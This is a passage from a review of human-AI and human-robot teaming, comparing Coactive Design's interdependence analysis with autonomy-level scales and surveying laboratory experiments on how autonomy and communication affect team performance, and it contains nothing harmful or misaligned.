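The table also grows quickly. If each of *n* parties could perform a subtask while the others support it, every row needs *n*² ratings, so two parties need four and ten need 100. Johnson and colleagues allow a column to stand for a role instead of an individual. This keeps the table smaller if a company runs nine identical agents, but not if each agent has different tools and knowledge.

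Calvert, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles*, used a simpler chart with one column for the operator and one for the robot. Green cells mark parts that generally work, and red cells mark parts that are missing or never work. When they analysed how an operator positions a robot in front of an object, two cells were red because the operator had no preview of the robot at its destination and no tool for checking whether it could reach the object from there. The chart therefore showed what to build next. But it describes only the current arrangement, so a designer can't use it to compare different ways of sharing the work.

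Even with a simpler chart, the hardest problem for general-purpose agents is still that identification starts from a list of tasks. The company could make that list because it knew it was moving a database, but the designer of an agent that might move a database one day and plan a conference the next cannot. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), a position paper that recommends Coactive Design for people working with AI agents, acknowledges that putting it into practice "remains a complex challenge". A frontier agent could perhaps draft a table at the start of each job, but the table would then rely on the agent's ratings of its own reliability, and a mistaken green rating might lead the engineer to stop checking work that needed it.

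Another approach, suggested by Calvert's humanoid robots, is to let people redesign the robot's behaviour as new tasks come up. An operator builds a behaviour out of smaller actions and can inspect, pause or edit it while the robot is operating. The robot can carry out a finished behaviour alone, even if it loses contact with the operator. The operator and robot still depend on each other when the operator creates a behaviour, repairs it or adapts it to a new place. In one session, adapting a door-opening behaviour from the laboratory to a break-room door took an hour and 54 minutes.

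Calvert, Penco and colleagues (2026), in a paper that shares the dissertation's title, report that their robot Alex went through a push door in 34 seconds and sorted six balls by colour in 45 seconds while a person interfered. An expert operator could create a new door behaviour from scratch in under two hours of active work. In the dissertation's repeated trials, Alex approached and opened a push door 11 times in a row and a pull door 12 times in a row. Calvert didn't repeat the full walk through the doorway because the walking software was unreliable and a fall could have wrecked the robot.

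These results show that expert operators can adapt the robots quickly, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to Coactive Design, because the system also relies on two other established ways of organising robot behaviour and no other team built a rival system for comparison. Calvert estimates that creating and adapting behaviours is 50 to 100 times faster than with DoorMan, a system that learns to open doors in simulation, but had to guess DoorMan's development times. Calvert also aims to make the system "maximally observable, predictable, and directable", whereas Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide only as much of these qualities as the chosen relationships need. An expert building a behaviour may well want to see everything, but an engineer waiting to approve a database switch probably doesn't.

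## Autonomy levels and the dispute over their use in design

A designer who makes the engineer an approver is using a kind of scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978, when they were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded it in 2000, and in that form it runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
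| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

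The scale measures different things at different levels. From level 2 to level 4, the computer leaves the person fewer options to choose from. At level 5 it can act only with the person's consent, while at level 6 it can act unless the person vetoes it. From level 7 to level 9, its freedom to act stays the same, and only the person's chance of hearing about its actions shrinks. The scale therefore included, from the start, a little of what interdependence researchers call observability, although it covers only whether the person is told anything, not what they are told.

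The model of 2000 gives a separate level to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. It does so because a single number poorly describes a machine that gathers information by itself but leaves the decision to a person. A hospital's sepsis alarm, for instance, might collect every patient's readings and calculate a risk score without help, suggest that a nurse call the doctor, and take no action itself. It would be high on the first two stages, in the middle on deciding and at the bottom on acting. The designer asks how these levels would affect people's workload, their awareness of what is going on, their trust in the machine and their skills, then adjusts the levels after considering how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

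The most familiar scale is probably the one for cars, published by the engineering standards body SAE International and adopted by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. A Level 0 car has no driving automation. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car monitors the road in some conditions, but the driver has to take over when it signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need the driver to take over within its limits, such as one city in good weather, and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. As Canellas and Haga point out in *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), manufacturers assign these levels according to what they intend a feature to do, not how it performs.

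### Scales for AI agents

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale on which an AI system rises from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user, so a "consultant" is the machine on one scale and the person on the other. The five roles differ in more than how often the agent asks:

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
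|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request, while the user plans | Controls the whole job |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan or takes over any task |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Pauses the agent and requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential step | Supplies what is missing, approves or rejects |
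| Observer | Works alone throughout | Watches a log and can switch everything off |

To illustrate the roles, Feng and colleagues imagine giving an agent the same request at every level, to explain the economic effects of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. When it is time to write the report, an agent whose user is a consultant might ask what the user wants in the report, while an agent whose user is an approver has already chosen a short bulleted document and only asks the user to confirm.

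At the observer level, the agent acts without asking, and the user can't redirect it except by shutting it down. A designer could separate these two properties. Many coding agents act without asking but accept a correction at any time, and they have no obvious place on the scale.

Feng and colleagues also propose using their levels to govern agents. An "autonomy certificate" would be a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, its tools and its surroundings. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, along with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent never exceeds that level. The body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. A developer who later gave the agent a tool for editing databases would have to renew the certificate. Certificates might also help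 someone assembling a team of agents. If every agent needed an operator, they would all wait for instructions, while agents that needed only observers might hardly communicate and would be hard to steer.

They suggest determining an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it succeeds often enough, it counts as an observer-level agent, the highest level. Otherwise, a tester gives approvals, then advice, and then more help until the agent reaches the required success rate. This fits awkwardly with their view that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability, because the test depends heavily on ability. Fong's robot, which asked about obstacles but decided for itself when nobody answered, might pass the first round and get the highest rating, although Fong designed it to consult people. An agent that runs unattended but usually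 fails would get a low rating. A certificate based on this test would therefore largely reflect an agent's ability, although its purpose is to limit what the agent may decide.

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, keep the two apart. They note that Sheridan's levels take a machine's ability for granted and specify who is responsible for starting, ending or interrupting its behaviour. For ability, they define a separate measure called fulfilment:

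$$\text{fulfilment} = \frac{|SP|}{|BP|}$$

Here *BP* is the set of all the ways events could unfold when the robot runs its program, from any starting state and within a time limit. *SP* is the subset that reaches the goal. If 800 of 1,000 possible runs succeed, the robot's fulfilment is 0.8, and it needs help in the other 200. A thermostat can score 1 at keeping a room cool because it attempts so little. Fulfilment therefore captures a robot's hard dependencies but not its soft ones.

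Developers have mostly built scales of permission into their products. When OpenAI launched Codex CLI, a coding agent, in 2025, it had three modes. In "Suggest", the agent asked before every edit and every command. In "Auto Edit", it asked only before running commands. In "Full Auto", it did both without asking, but only within a single folder and without network access. Singapore's government also addressed permission in January 2026, when it published a governance framework for agents and asked organisations to decide at which points a person must approve an agent's actions.

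### What levels do well

Autonomy levels let people who have never met agree quickly on who may do what. An engineer who hears that an unfamiliar agent needs approval for consequential steps knows roughly what to expect. Levels also suit rules that need a threshold. A company can forbid its agents to spend money without approval, and its payment software can enforce this regardless of what an agent reports about itself. A rule that agents must be observable is much harder to enforce, because someone has to judge what a particular user can tell about the agent from a particular screen.

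Levels can also settle who is responsible, and so whom to blame for an accident, but that person may not be able to do the job the level assigns. The duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the car between driving Levels 2 and 3. In March 2018, Walter Huang, an engineer at Apple, died after his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla responded that the crash could only have happened if he wasn't paying attention, and that the car had given him several warnings. A Level 2 driver has to supervise the system, judge when to switch it on and off, and take over the whole task immediately when necessary. Canellas and Haga call this "leftover allocation", because engineers automate what they can and leave the driver the rest. They add that researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't monitor a system for long.

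### Objections and replies

In 2011, Johnson and colleagues complained that all established approaches to cooperation between people and machines relied on levels, both to judge machines and to divide up tasks. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reached a similar view in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and recommended that the department abandon levels altogether. The task force favoured automation and thought the military underused proven functions such as automatic landing. But it objected that the armed services had turned Sheridan's descriptions into roadmaps, in which each level was a more advanced machine to build next. It thought this drew attention away from the people working with the machines and produced brittle designs that needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

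Bradshaw and colleagues then made the usefulness of levels as a basis for such roadmaps the second of their seven myths. The other six are:

- autonomy has a single dimension;
- it is a "widget", a component that engineers can simply add;
- autonomous systems really are autonomous;
- full autonomy removes the need for collaboration;
- more autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human ability;
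- full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

They dispute the idea that autonomous systems really are autonomous, pointing out that even a Navy SEAL, who seems highly independent, relies on the rest of the team and on the wider mission. The paper draws heavily on the board's findings, and the board's report cites work by David Woods, who co-wrote the paper. The agreement between the paper and the report is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

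In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the dispute. David Kaber, who had developed an influential set of levels with Mica Endsley, opened it with a paper that accepted some of the criticism but defended levels as a basis for design. Sheridan, Wickens, Endsley and several critics replied.

One objection is that a level describes only a single moment. The task force pointed out that a mission involves many functions at once, and that people and computers may share each of them differently from one phase to the next. A drone can therefore be at several levels at once and at different ones an hour later. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a related problem at airlines in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Several airlines based policies on a simple ladder of levels and later abandoned it. Pilots can switch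 on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the combinations have no natural order. Similarly, if one AI agent answers customers freely but asks before every refund, and another issues refunds freely but asks before every answer, it isn't obvious which has the higher level.

Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, allows for this by giving each task its own level, which can shift as needs change. This answers the objection, but Jamieson and Skraaning warn that adding more scales and shifts leads towards describing every arrangement separately. Researchers would then lose the general predictions that were supposed to make levels useful to designers.

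Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels leave out the person's work. They argue that effective teamwork involves more than dividing up tasks, because members can also support each other. This is only partly fair to Sheridan's scale, since several of its steps include the person's actions, such as approving, vetoing or asking, though the scale doesn't cover what the person needs to do them well. Kaber proposed more detailed levels that would include the expected effects on a person's workload, awareness and performance in normal and abnormal conditions. His version of Level 3 driving gives the driver more to do than SAE's, particularly in navigation and monitoring, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

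Two other contributors wanted to keep levels but rely on them less. Kaber (2019) summarises their replies in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*. Endsley's model treats the level of autonomy as one design variable among several, alongside the interface and the way the parties interact, so the level doesn't have to describe the person's whole job. Christopher Miller accepted that dividing a complex problem into levels can isolate some causes and effects, but he thought it also discards details designers need. He also thought people and machines should share an understanding of the task so they can negotiate who does what.

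The most important objection for a designer comes from Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who also contributed to the special issue. They argue that designers can use levels to compare arrangements only after building them. If one proposed agent is at level 4 and another at level 6, a designer can't tell from the numbers alone which to prefer. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends a model that predicts that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but makes failures harder to handle. He argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others would meet some of the concerns about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such predictions hold for experts doing complex work, and don't expect finer levels to help. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone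 found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

Sheridan conceded a great deal in his reply. He had never intended levels as "a prescription for designing automation", as Canellas and Haga quote him, and he considered the driving levels a key example of a scale that doesn't suit its context. He also doubted that there could be a science of dividing work between people and machines. According to EE World Online, he expected the design of large systems to remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". His point about intent is a good defence of the 1978 scale, which designers had put to a use he didn't intend. It is less convincing for the four-stage model, which he and his co-authors did offer as a basis for deciding what to automate.

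If Sheridan is right about trial and error, Coactive Design can't avoid it either. Johnson's own team learned only through repeated failures how much control the operator needed over the script for picking up the hose. The interdependence analysis table can at least show which features are worth trying before anyone builds them. Experiments are needed to test whether those features produce better results than a design chosen by autonomy level.

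The task force's replacement for levels also shows how hard it is to leave them behind. Designers using it consider who uses a system, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, how the work changes between launch and return, and what trade-offs the system involves, such as performing as well as possible in expected conditions or coping better with unexpected ones. This covers much more than a level does. But the Defense Science Board still wanted to focus design on the "explicit allocation of cognitive functions and responsibilities", which sounds a lot like the "who does what" question that Dekker and Woods had urged developers to stop asking.

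### Two agents at the same level

Kaber would use both approaches, at different stages of a project. He assigns levels mainly to the concept phase, when engineers consider which ways of sharing the work are feasible. He assigns Coactive Design to detailed design, prototype testing and later revisions. This is sensible, but starting with levels carries a risk. A company that decides at the start that its staff will be approvers may never consider having a person do the work with the agent's help.

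Even as a summary of a finished interdependence design, an autonomy level can leave out details that affect how well a person catches the agent's mistakes. Suppose an animal shelter and a choir each use an agent to pay their bills, and both agents need the treasurer's approval for payments above £2,000. For these payments, both treasurers are approvers on Feng and colleagues' scale, and both agents are at level 5 on Sheridan's. The shelter's agent shows the treasurer the supplier's name, the amount and a button. The choir's agent also shows that the supplier's bank details changed last week, that the request came from an unfamiliar email address and that no order matches the invoice. It holds approved payments until the evening so that the treasurer can cancel them. If a swindler sends both organisations the same false invoice, the shelter is much more likely to pay it.

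A reader can work out the choir's level from its design but can't recover the design from the level, which omits the part that determines whether the treasurer's approval is worth anything. Feng and colleagues list how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for agents that need an approver.

Suppose instead that the choir keeps all the displays but drops the approval rule and the delay. The treasurer can still see why the agent paid each bill and give it new instructions. But if the treasurer is away when the false invoice arrives, the money may be gone before anyone looks. Whether to require consent before an irreversible step is a separate design decision, and an autonomy level makes it explicit.

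### Laws based on levels and on requirements

In 2020, Canellas and Haga wrote that Level 2 was the highest level of driving automation that many US states allowed without formal regulation. Such a threshold is easy to apply, but it relies on the manufacturer's own description of what a feature is for. A company has a reason to call its system Level 2 and leave supervision to the driver, whether or not drivers can realistically provide it. The SAE standard includes the caveat that it "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) argue that a scale intended to give engineers some clarity now benefits developers far more than the public.

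Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies mainly on requirements. It obliges providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Much of this amounts to observability and directability. The article supports predictability only indirectly, by requiring that overseers understand what the system can and can't do. It also doesn't require the system to detect whether its overseer is overloaded or has misunderstood something.

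Even this article uses levels to some extent. It requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, context and "level of autonomy", although the Act provides no scale for measuring autonomy. It also includes an approval rule of the kind a level describes. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

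The EU AI Act's oversight requirements are more open to interpretation than a threshold would be. Whether someone can interpret a hiring system's output correctly depends on the person, the display and the time available, and the Act requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission expected technical standards to supply the details, but they were late, and in November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 14 isn't yet binding, so there is no record of how regulators interpret it. Once it applies, it still won't cover most coding agents, because ordinary software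 development isn't among the Act's high-risk uses.

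## Laboratory experiments that vary how much a machine partner does alone

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich objected that designers can't use autonomy levels to predict which of two arrangements will work better. An experimenter can find out by building the same machine partner at several levels of autonomy and watching people work with each version. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) did this in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, using a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. Their study, the founding experiment of the interdependence tradition, tested the claim that a more autonomous partner can make a team perform worse.

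### One agent in four versions

In the game, a person and a software agent each steer an avatar through nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks. Together they must bring the blocks to a drop zone in a set order, such as red, then blue, then green. They can't see each other, and each can see only the blocks in their current room. One player could collect all the blocks alone, but two players who coordinate should be faster, so the task offers plenty of soft interdependence.

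The agent came in four versions:

| Version | Orders the person could give | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Go to a room, enter it, go to a block, pick it up, put it down | Nothing |
| Combined steps | Go to and enter a room, deliver a block | Nothing |
| Find and deliver | Find a colour, deliver a colour | Which room to search |
| Whole job | Complete the task | Which room to search, which colour to handle, and whether to search or deliver |

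The agent never made a mistake. It remembered every room it had visited and carried out each order efficiently. Johnson and colleagues designed it this way to rule out over-trust, so that any trouble would come from coordination. They also deliberately left out almost all support for interdependence. The agent reported when it had completed an order but not what it had seen, and the two players had no way to agree on who would do what.

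Johnson and colleagues expected that as the agent did more by itself, it would become less of a burden to manage but more opaque, meaning that people would be less able to tell what it was doing or would do next. They thought the growing opacity would at some point cancel out the benefit of the lighter burden, so the most autonomous version would not produce the best team.

They recruited 24 students at Delft University of Technology, who played once with each version and then ranked all four. The rankings came out as predicted. The agent became less demanding to work with as it did more, and players became less aware of its current and future actions. A Friedman test, which checks whether people's rankings agree more than they would by chance, gave a χ² of 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, when anything above 7.8 was significant. For *n* people ranking *k* versions, dividing χ² by its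 largest possible value gives Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For opacity:

$$W = \frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)} = \frac{49.7}{24 \times 3} \approx 0.69$$

The same calculation gives about 0.48 for burden, so the students agreed more about losing track of the agent than about how much work it saved them.

### Did the most autonomous agent make the team worse?

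As the agent did more, average completion times first improved and then got worse, as expected. But the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in five.

Johnson and colleagues nevertheless stress that the whole-job agent did not give the fastest time for 83% of participants (20 of 24). This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. If the version made no difference, each of the four versions would still fail to be the fastest for 75% of participants (18 of 24) on average, and chance alone would produce 20 or more about a quarter of the time.

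Game times may have varied too much to reveal an effect. Johnson and colleagues estimate that times varied by about 160 seconds from one run to the next, while errors such as redundant work added around 30 seconds. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation, the average of 24 games would be uncertain by about 33 seconds. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the whole-job agent slowed teams down. In *RT4T*, a later paper that describes the experiment again, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues still list time among the measures on which performance turned downwards.

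The errors are more suggestive. Players lost ten boxes in 96 games, by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. Five losses happened with the whole-job agent and three with the single-step agent. Johnson and colleagues attribute the five to opacity and the three to the heavy workload. Both explanations are plausible, but ten losses are very weak evidence. If losses were equally likely with every version of the agent, at least five of the ten would occur in the whole-job games about 8% of the time.

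The whole-job agent also blocked the person from entering a room far more often than the other versions did. It was almost the only version with which both players spent time carrying blocks of the same colour, wasting effort because the team needed just one of each. The design of the comparison partly caused this duplication, because only the whole-job agent chose its own colours and so only it could go after a colour the person was already fetching.

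The agent spent far less time waiting for orders as its autonomy increased, but the numbers of rooms entered and boxes delivered hardly changed.

When asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants named the one with the find-and-deliver agent and 17% the one with the whole-job agent. They also most wanted to play with the find-and-deliver agent again. They found it predictable and liked that it was "automatic, but still have control". One reason they gave for preferring it was that it was the cleverest, although the whole-job agent could do more. These are opinions, not measurements of performance, but they matter to a designer who wants people to keep using an agent.

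A more serious limitation than the small numbers is that the experiment didn't include an agent that did the whole job while also telling its partner "I have the red block" or "that room is empty" and using similar messages from its partner. That comparison matters most to a designer. Such an agent might have beaten all four versions tested, or it might have made no difference. Johnson and colleagues conclude that considering interdependence during design can reduce the problems they found, but they didn't test this.

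The agent also reported less often as its autonomy increased. It reported only when it had completed an order, so a player who gave one large order instead of many small ones heard almost nothing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people lose track of a silent partner when it does more by itself, but much weaker evidence that this happens when the partner communicates.

### What people tell each other in the same game

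Johnson and colleagues ran a small second experiment, described in the *RT4T* paper, in which 12 people played the game in teams of two to eight. There were no software agents, and players could talk freely. About 60% of what they said was about either the state of the world, such as where they had seen a yellow block, or progress, such as having just picked one up. A team could finish the game without sharing any of this information.

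When the order of the blocks mattered little, players mostly told each other locations and divided up the work. As the required order became more complicated, they tried to coordinate more often and their talk shifted mainly to progress updates, since a player holding the fourth block needs to know whether the third has arrived.

Johnson and colleagues treat the frequency of these messages as a sign of their importance. Frequency is a reasonable guide to what an agent should be able to report, and it gives a designer a better starting list than guesswork. However, people also say many things that don't help, and the paper doesn't compare the scores of talkative and quiet teams.

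### Changing what the agent reports

In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) used the same game to study communication directly. Their agent told the person what it saw and what it was doing. It also adapted to the person's messages, so if the person said they were going to search one room, the agent went to another. In one condition, the agent also explained the purpose of each action, for example, that it was going to a room "to search for an orange block".

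The explanations made no difference to speed. Sixteen people took an average of 596 seconds with explanations and 593 seconds without them (p = 0.95). But they felt better informed with explanations, and rated how well they knew what the agent was doing at 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.1 without. Ten of the 16 thought the agent told them too little when it gave no explanations.

As Harbers and colleagues point out, players could usually work out the agent's reasons from its actions, and reading the explanations may have taken up some of the time they saved. Both versions of the agent already gave the kind of support Johnson's team had left out. The study suggests that extra information can stop helping once a partner reports the basics, but it doesn't show how much reporting the basics helps, because it didn't include a silent agent for comparison.

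A decade later, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, included one. They had 72 people search a simulated disaster site together with a virtual robot, RescueBot, and bring eight victims to safety. The robot behaved in the same way for everyone but communicated in one of four styles:

- the silent robot spoke only to ask for help it couldn't do without;
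- the transparent robot reported what it found and what it was doing;
- the explainable robot also gave its reasons;
- the adaptive robot usually gave a reason only once, and dropped less important messages when time was short.

Each participant worked with one style on two tasks. In the divided task, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and a separate place to bring them. In the shared task, they had to bring all eight to one place in a fixed order. The robot also couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell injured children apart, so it needed the person's help.

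To measure what people knew about the robot, Verhagen and colleagues paused each task twice and asked eight questions, such as where the robot was and which areas it had searched. In the divided task, people with the silent robot answered 18% of the questions correctly, about what guessing would produce with five options. With the other three styles, people answered 42% to 47% correctly. Communication also raised people's trust in the robot and their sense of understanding it, and there was no evidence that it added to their workload.

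The study found no significant effect of communication style on team performance, a score that combined speed, correct order and the share of victims rescued. But teams with the silent robot ranked lowest in both tasks, and only 18 people tried each style, so a larger study might well find a benefit. For now, the evidence that observability improves people's knowledge of their partner is considerably stronger than the evidence that it improves the team's results.

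The shared task lowered performance and trust and raised workload. Verhagen and colleagues created the extra interdependence by taking abilities away from the robot and imposing a common order, so these results don't count against interdependence as a design aim. Coactive Design doesn't recommend making a robot worse at carrying people so that it needs help.

The shared task did make people pay more attention. Even with the silent robot, they answered 56% of the questions correctly, up from 18%. Schuster and Jentsch (2013) had predicted something similar in *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams*. They argued that a highly autonomous robot leaves people unaware of what is happening when the task lets them ignore the robot, but not when they need its information for their own work. A guard who watches one room while a robot watches the next has a reason to follow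 the robot's reports, because someone who leaves one room may enter the other. The guard has much less reason to follow them if the robot is in a different building.

The RescueBot results fit this prediction but don't really test it. Some of the questions differed between the tasks, and two questions in the shared task asked which victims the robot couldn't carry or identify, so their answers stayed the same throughout. The study also didn't vary how much the robot decided alone.

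In *Improving the interaction of Older Adults with Socially Assistive Robots*, Olatunji, Markfeld and colleagues (2021) had older adults set a table with a robot's help, and varied both the robot's autonomy and its transparency, meaning how much it told its user. The effect of each factor depended on the other. People took a more active part when they had to control some of the robot's actions, though this also depended on its transparency. If that holds more widely, designers would need to choose autonomy and transparency together, because the best level of autonomy may depend on how much the robot tells its user.

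Olatunji, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, in *Levels of Automation and Transparency*, consider it important that older people remain active when a robot assists them. A robot that sets the whole table quickly and flawlessly could therefore be the wrong design, because it leaves the person with nothing to do.

### Robots that choose their own next task

Experiments with physical robots suggest that people work better with a robot that acts without waiting for orders, at least when it takes their work into account. The Blocks World result could leave the opposite impression.

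Shah, Wiken and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System*, asked 16 people to build three structures from toy blocks. The person did all the building, and a wheeled robot called Nexi could fetch bags of parts. Half of the participants told Nexi which bag to bring each time. For the other half, the Chaski software chose what Nexi should fetch and when, using a plan of the whole job, estimates of how long each step would take, and the person's announcements of starting or finishing a step. When several choices would work, it picked the one that would keep the person waiting least.

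Chaski cut people's idle time, when they watched the robot with nothing to build, from 44 seconds to 6. People in the Chaski group also agreed more strongly that the robot was trustworthy, but the two groups' answers to the other 16 statements didn't differ significantly.

The whole task took 11 to 15 minutes on average, so the 38 seconds saved were a small part of it. Teams with Chaski finished 7% to 12% sooner, but with eight people in each group the difference wasn't significant. Idle time is also an imperfect measure of performance. The Blocks World agent, for example, became much busier without making the team clearly faster.

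Nexi with Chaski chose its own tasks, as the whole-job agent did. Unlike that agent, Chaski received updates about the person's progress and could use them. This supports the interdependence view that self-direction works better when partners can keep track of each other. But Shah and colleagues didn't test a robot that chose its own tasks while ignoring the person, so some of the improvement may have come from the person not having to give orders.

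In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009) also gave a robot more initiative, letting it make decisions and act on them by itself in the interest of the team. People accepted this, saw the robot as more of a team member and found it easier to interact with.

A robot can also decide what the people do. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues set up a small imitation factory where a participant, a human assistant and a robot worked together on eight Lego kits. All three could fetch the kits, but only the people could assemble them. Each of the 24 participants worked under three arrangements, which differed in who assigned the tasks. The robot always decided the order in which the team did the tasks.

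| Who assigned the tasks | Time to plan | Time to fetch and build |
|---|---|---|
| The participant assigned everyone's | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant chose their own and the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot assigned everyone's | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

In Gombolay and colleagues' experiment, participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned everything, and least willing if they had to do all the assigning themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer the shared arrangement. Most participants seemed to care more about belonging to an efficient team than about having a say in the schedule, but one wrote that "there is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

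This finding challenges the view that people always want to keep control. It challenges the interdependence view less, because the robot that took over the scheduling remained easy to follow. It told people when to start each task, and they confirmed when they had started and finished. Scheduling also suits machines unusually well. A computer can compare many possible assignments in seconds, whereas the participants had to write theirs on paper.

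The participants, mostly students and young professionals, spent 90 minutes with the robot, which posed no threat to their jobs. Factory workers who expected to take its instructions for years might feel differently, and Gombolay and colleagues recommend a longer study with such workers. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, concludes that across the robot studies it covers, good teamwork depended more on keeping a meaningful role for people than on maximising the robot's independence. In the Lego factory, people kept the building work and were happy to give up the planning, so a meaningful role doesn't have to include every decision.

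Gombolay and colleagues also noticed, after the fact, that people who chose only their own tasks tended to pick work that didn't depend on anyone else's, more often than people who assigned tasks to the whole team. Because the difference was small, the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis to test. If it holds up, giving people partial control could lead them to avoid the coordination that would make the team faster.

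### Counting how often partners rely on each other

In all these experiments, researchers judged cooperation by its results or by what participants thought of it. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, tried to count it directly. They describe every action in a game by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before a player can perform it, and by the facts that it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if what the earlier one makes true is something that the later one requires:

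$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k}), \quad i \neq j$$

Here player *j* acts at time *t*, and player *i* acts *k* steps later. The interdependence counts as constructive only if the object involved also ends up as part of the goal and the players do not simply pass it back and forth.

Suppose Maya and an AI partner are playing Overcooked, a video game in which each soup needs three onions. Maya puts an onion on the counter between them, which makes the condition "onion on counter" true. Her partner then picks it up, which requires that condition. If the onion ends up in a soup they serve, the pair has achieved one constructive interdependence. If Maya passes all three onions this way, the soup counts for three. If her partner gets all three from the dispenser instead, the soup counts for none, although it earns the same number of points. If her partner hands the onion back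 to Maya unchanged, the exchange counts as non-constructive.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people to play with four kinds of AI partner, all of which earlier researchers had trained to cooperate with strangers. In one of the two kitchens they used, neither player could make a soup alone (hard interdependence). In the other, cooperation was optional.

Teams that passed more objects usefully also scored more points, with a correlation of 0.81 in the kitchen that required cooperation but only 0.19 in the kitchen where it was optional. People playing with a partner called COLE averaged 76 points in the optional kitchen, with fewer than two constructive interdependencies per game, and 57 points in the required kitchen, with about 11. An agent's score on a task it could do alone was therefore a poor guide to how well it worked with someone, as Clark's comparison between solos and duets would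 suggest.

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the AI partners also left between 70% and 98% of people's attempted handovers unused, compared with roughly 40% in the kitchen where it was required. These figures probably overstate how often the AI partners turned down a real offer, because the measure treats any onion placed on the counter as a possible handover, even if the player only wanted to free their hands.

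It is also fair to ask whether the missing cooperation mattered. When each agent played with a copy of itself in the optional kitchen, COLE and another agent, HSP, both earned 120 points, although COLE averaged about ten constructive interdependencies and HSP fewer than two. Biswas and colleagues then retrained three kinds of agent with a bonus for constructive interdependence:

$$r_{\text{modified}} = r_{\text{task}} + 0.3 \times r_{\text{teaming}}$$

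The agents cooperated more and earned about as many points as before, so developers could train for cooperation without lowering scores much, at least in this game. Any benefit of the extra cooperation would have to be something other than a higher score, perhaps that an agent copes better with a partner who expects help.

The measure covers only the facts that researchers choose to encode. In the kitchen, those facts were about objects such as onions, dishes and soups, so a player who stepped aside to let the other reach the pot would get no credit. Biswas and colleagues use a rescue example to show that the measure can also cover information. When a firefighter finds a victim, "victim's location known" becomes true, and a nurse needs that fact before setting out. Language-model agents coordinate largely by talking, so to apply the measure to trials with them, researchers would have to encode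 what each party has told the other and whether the other used it.

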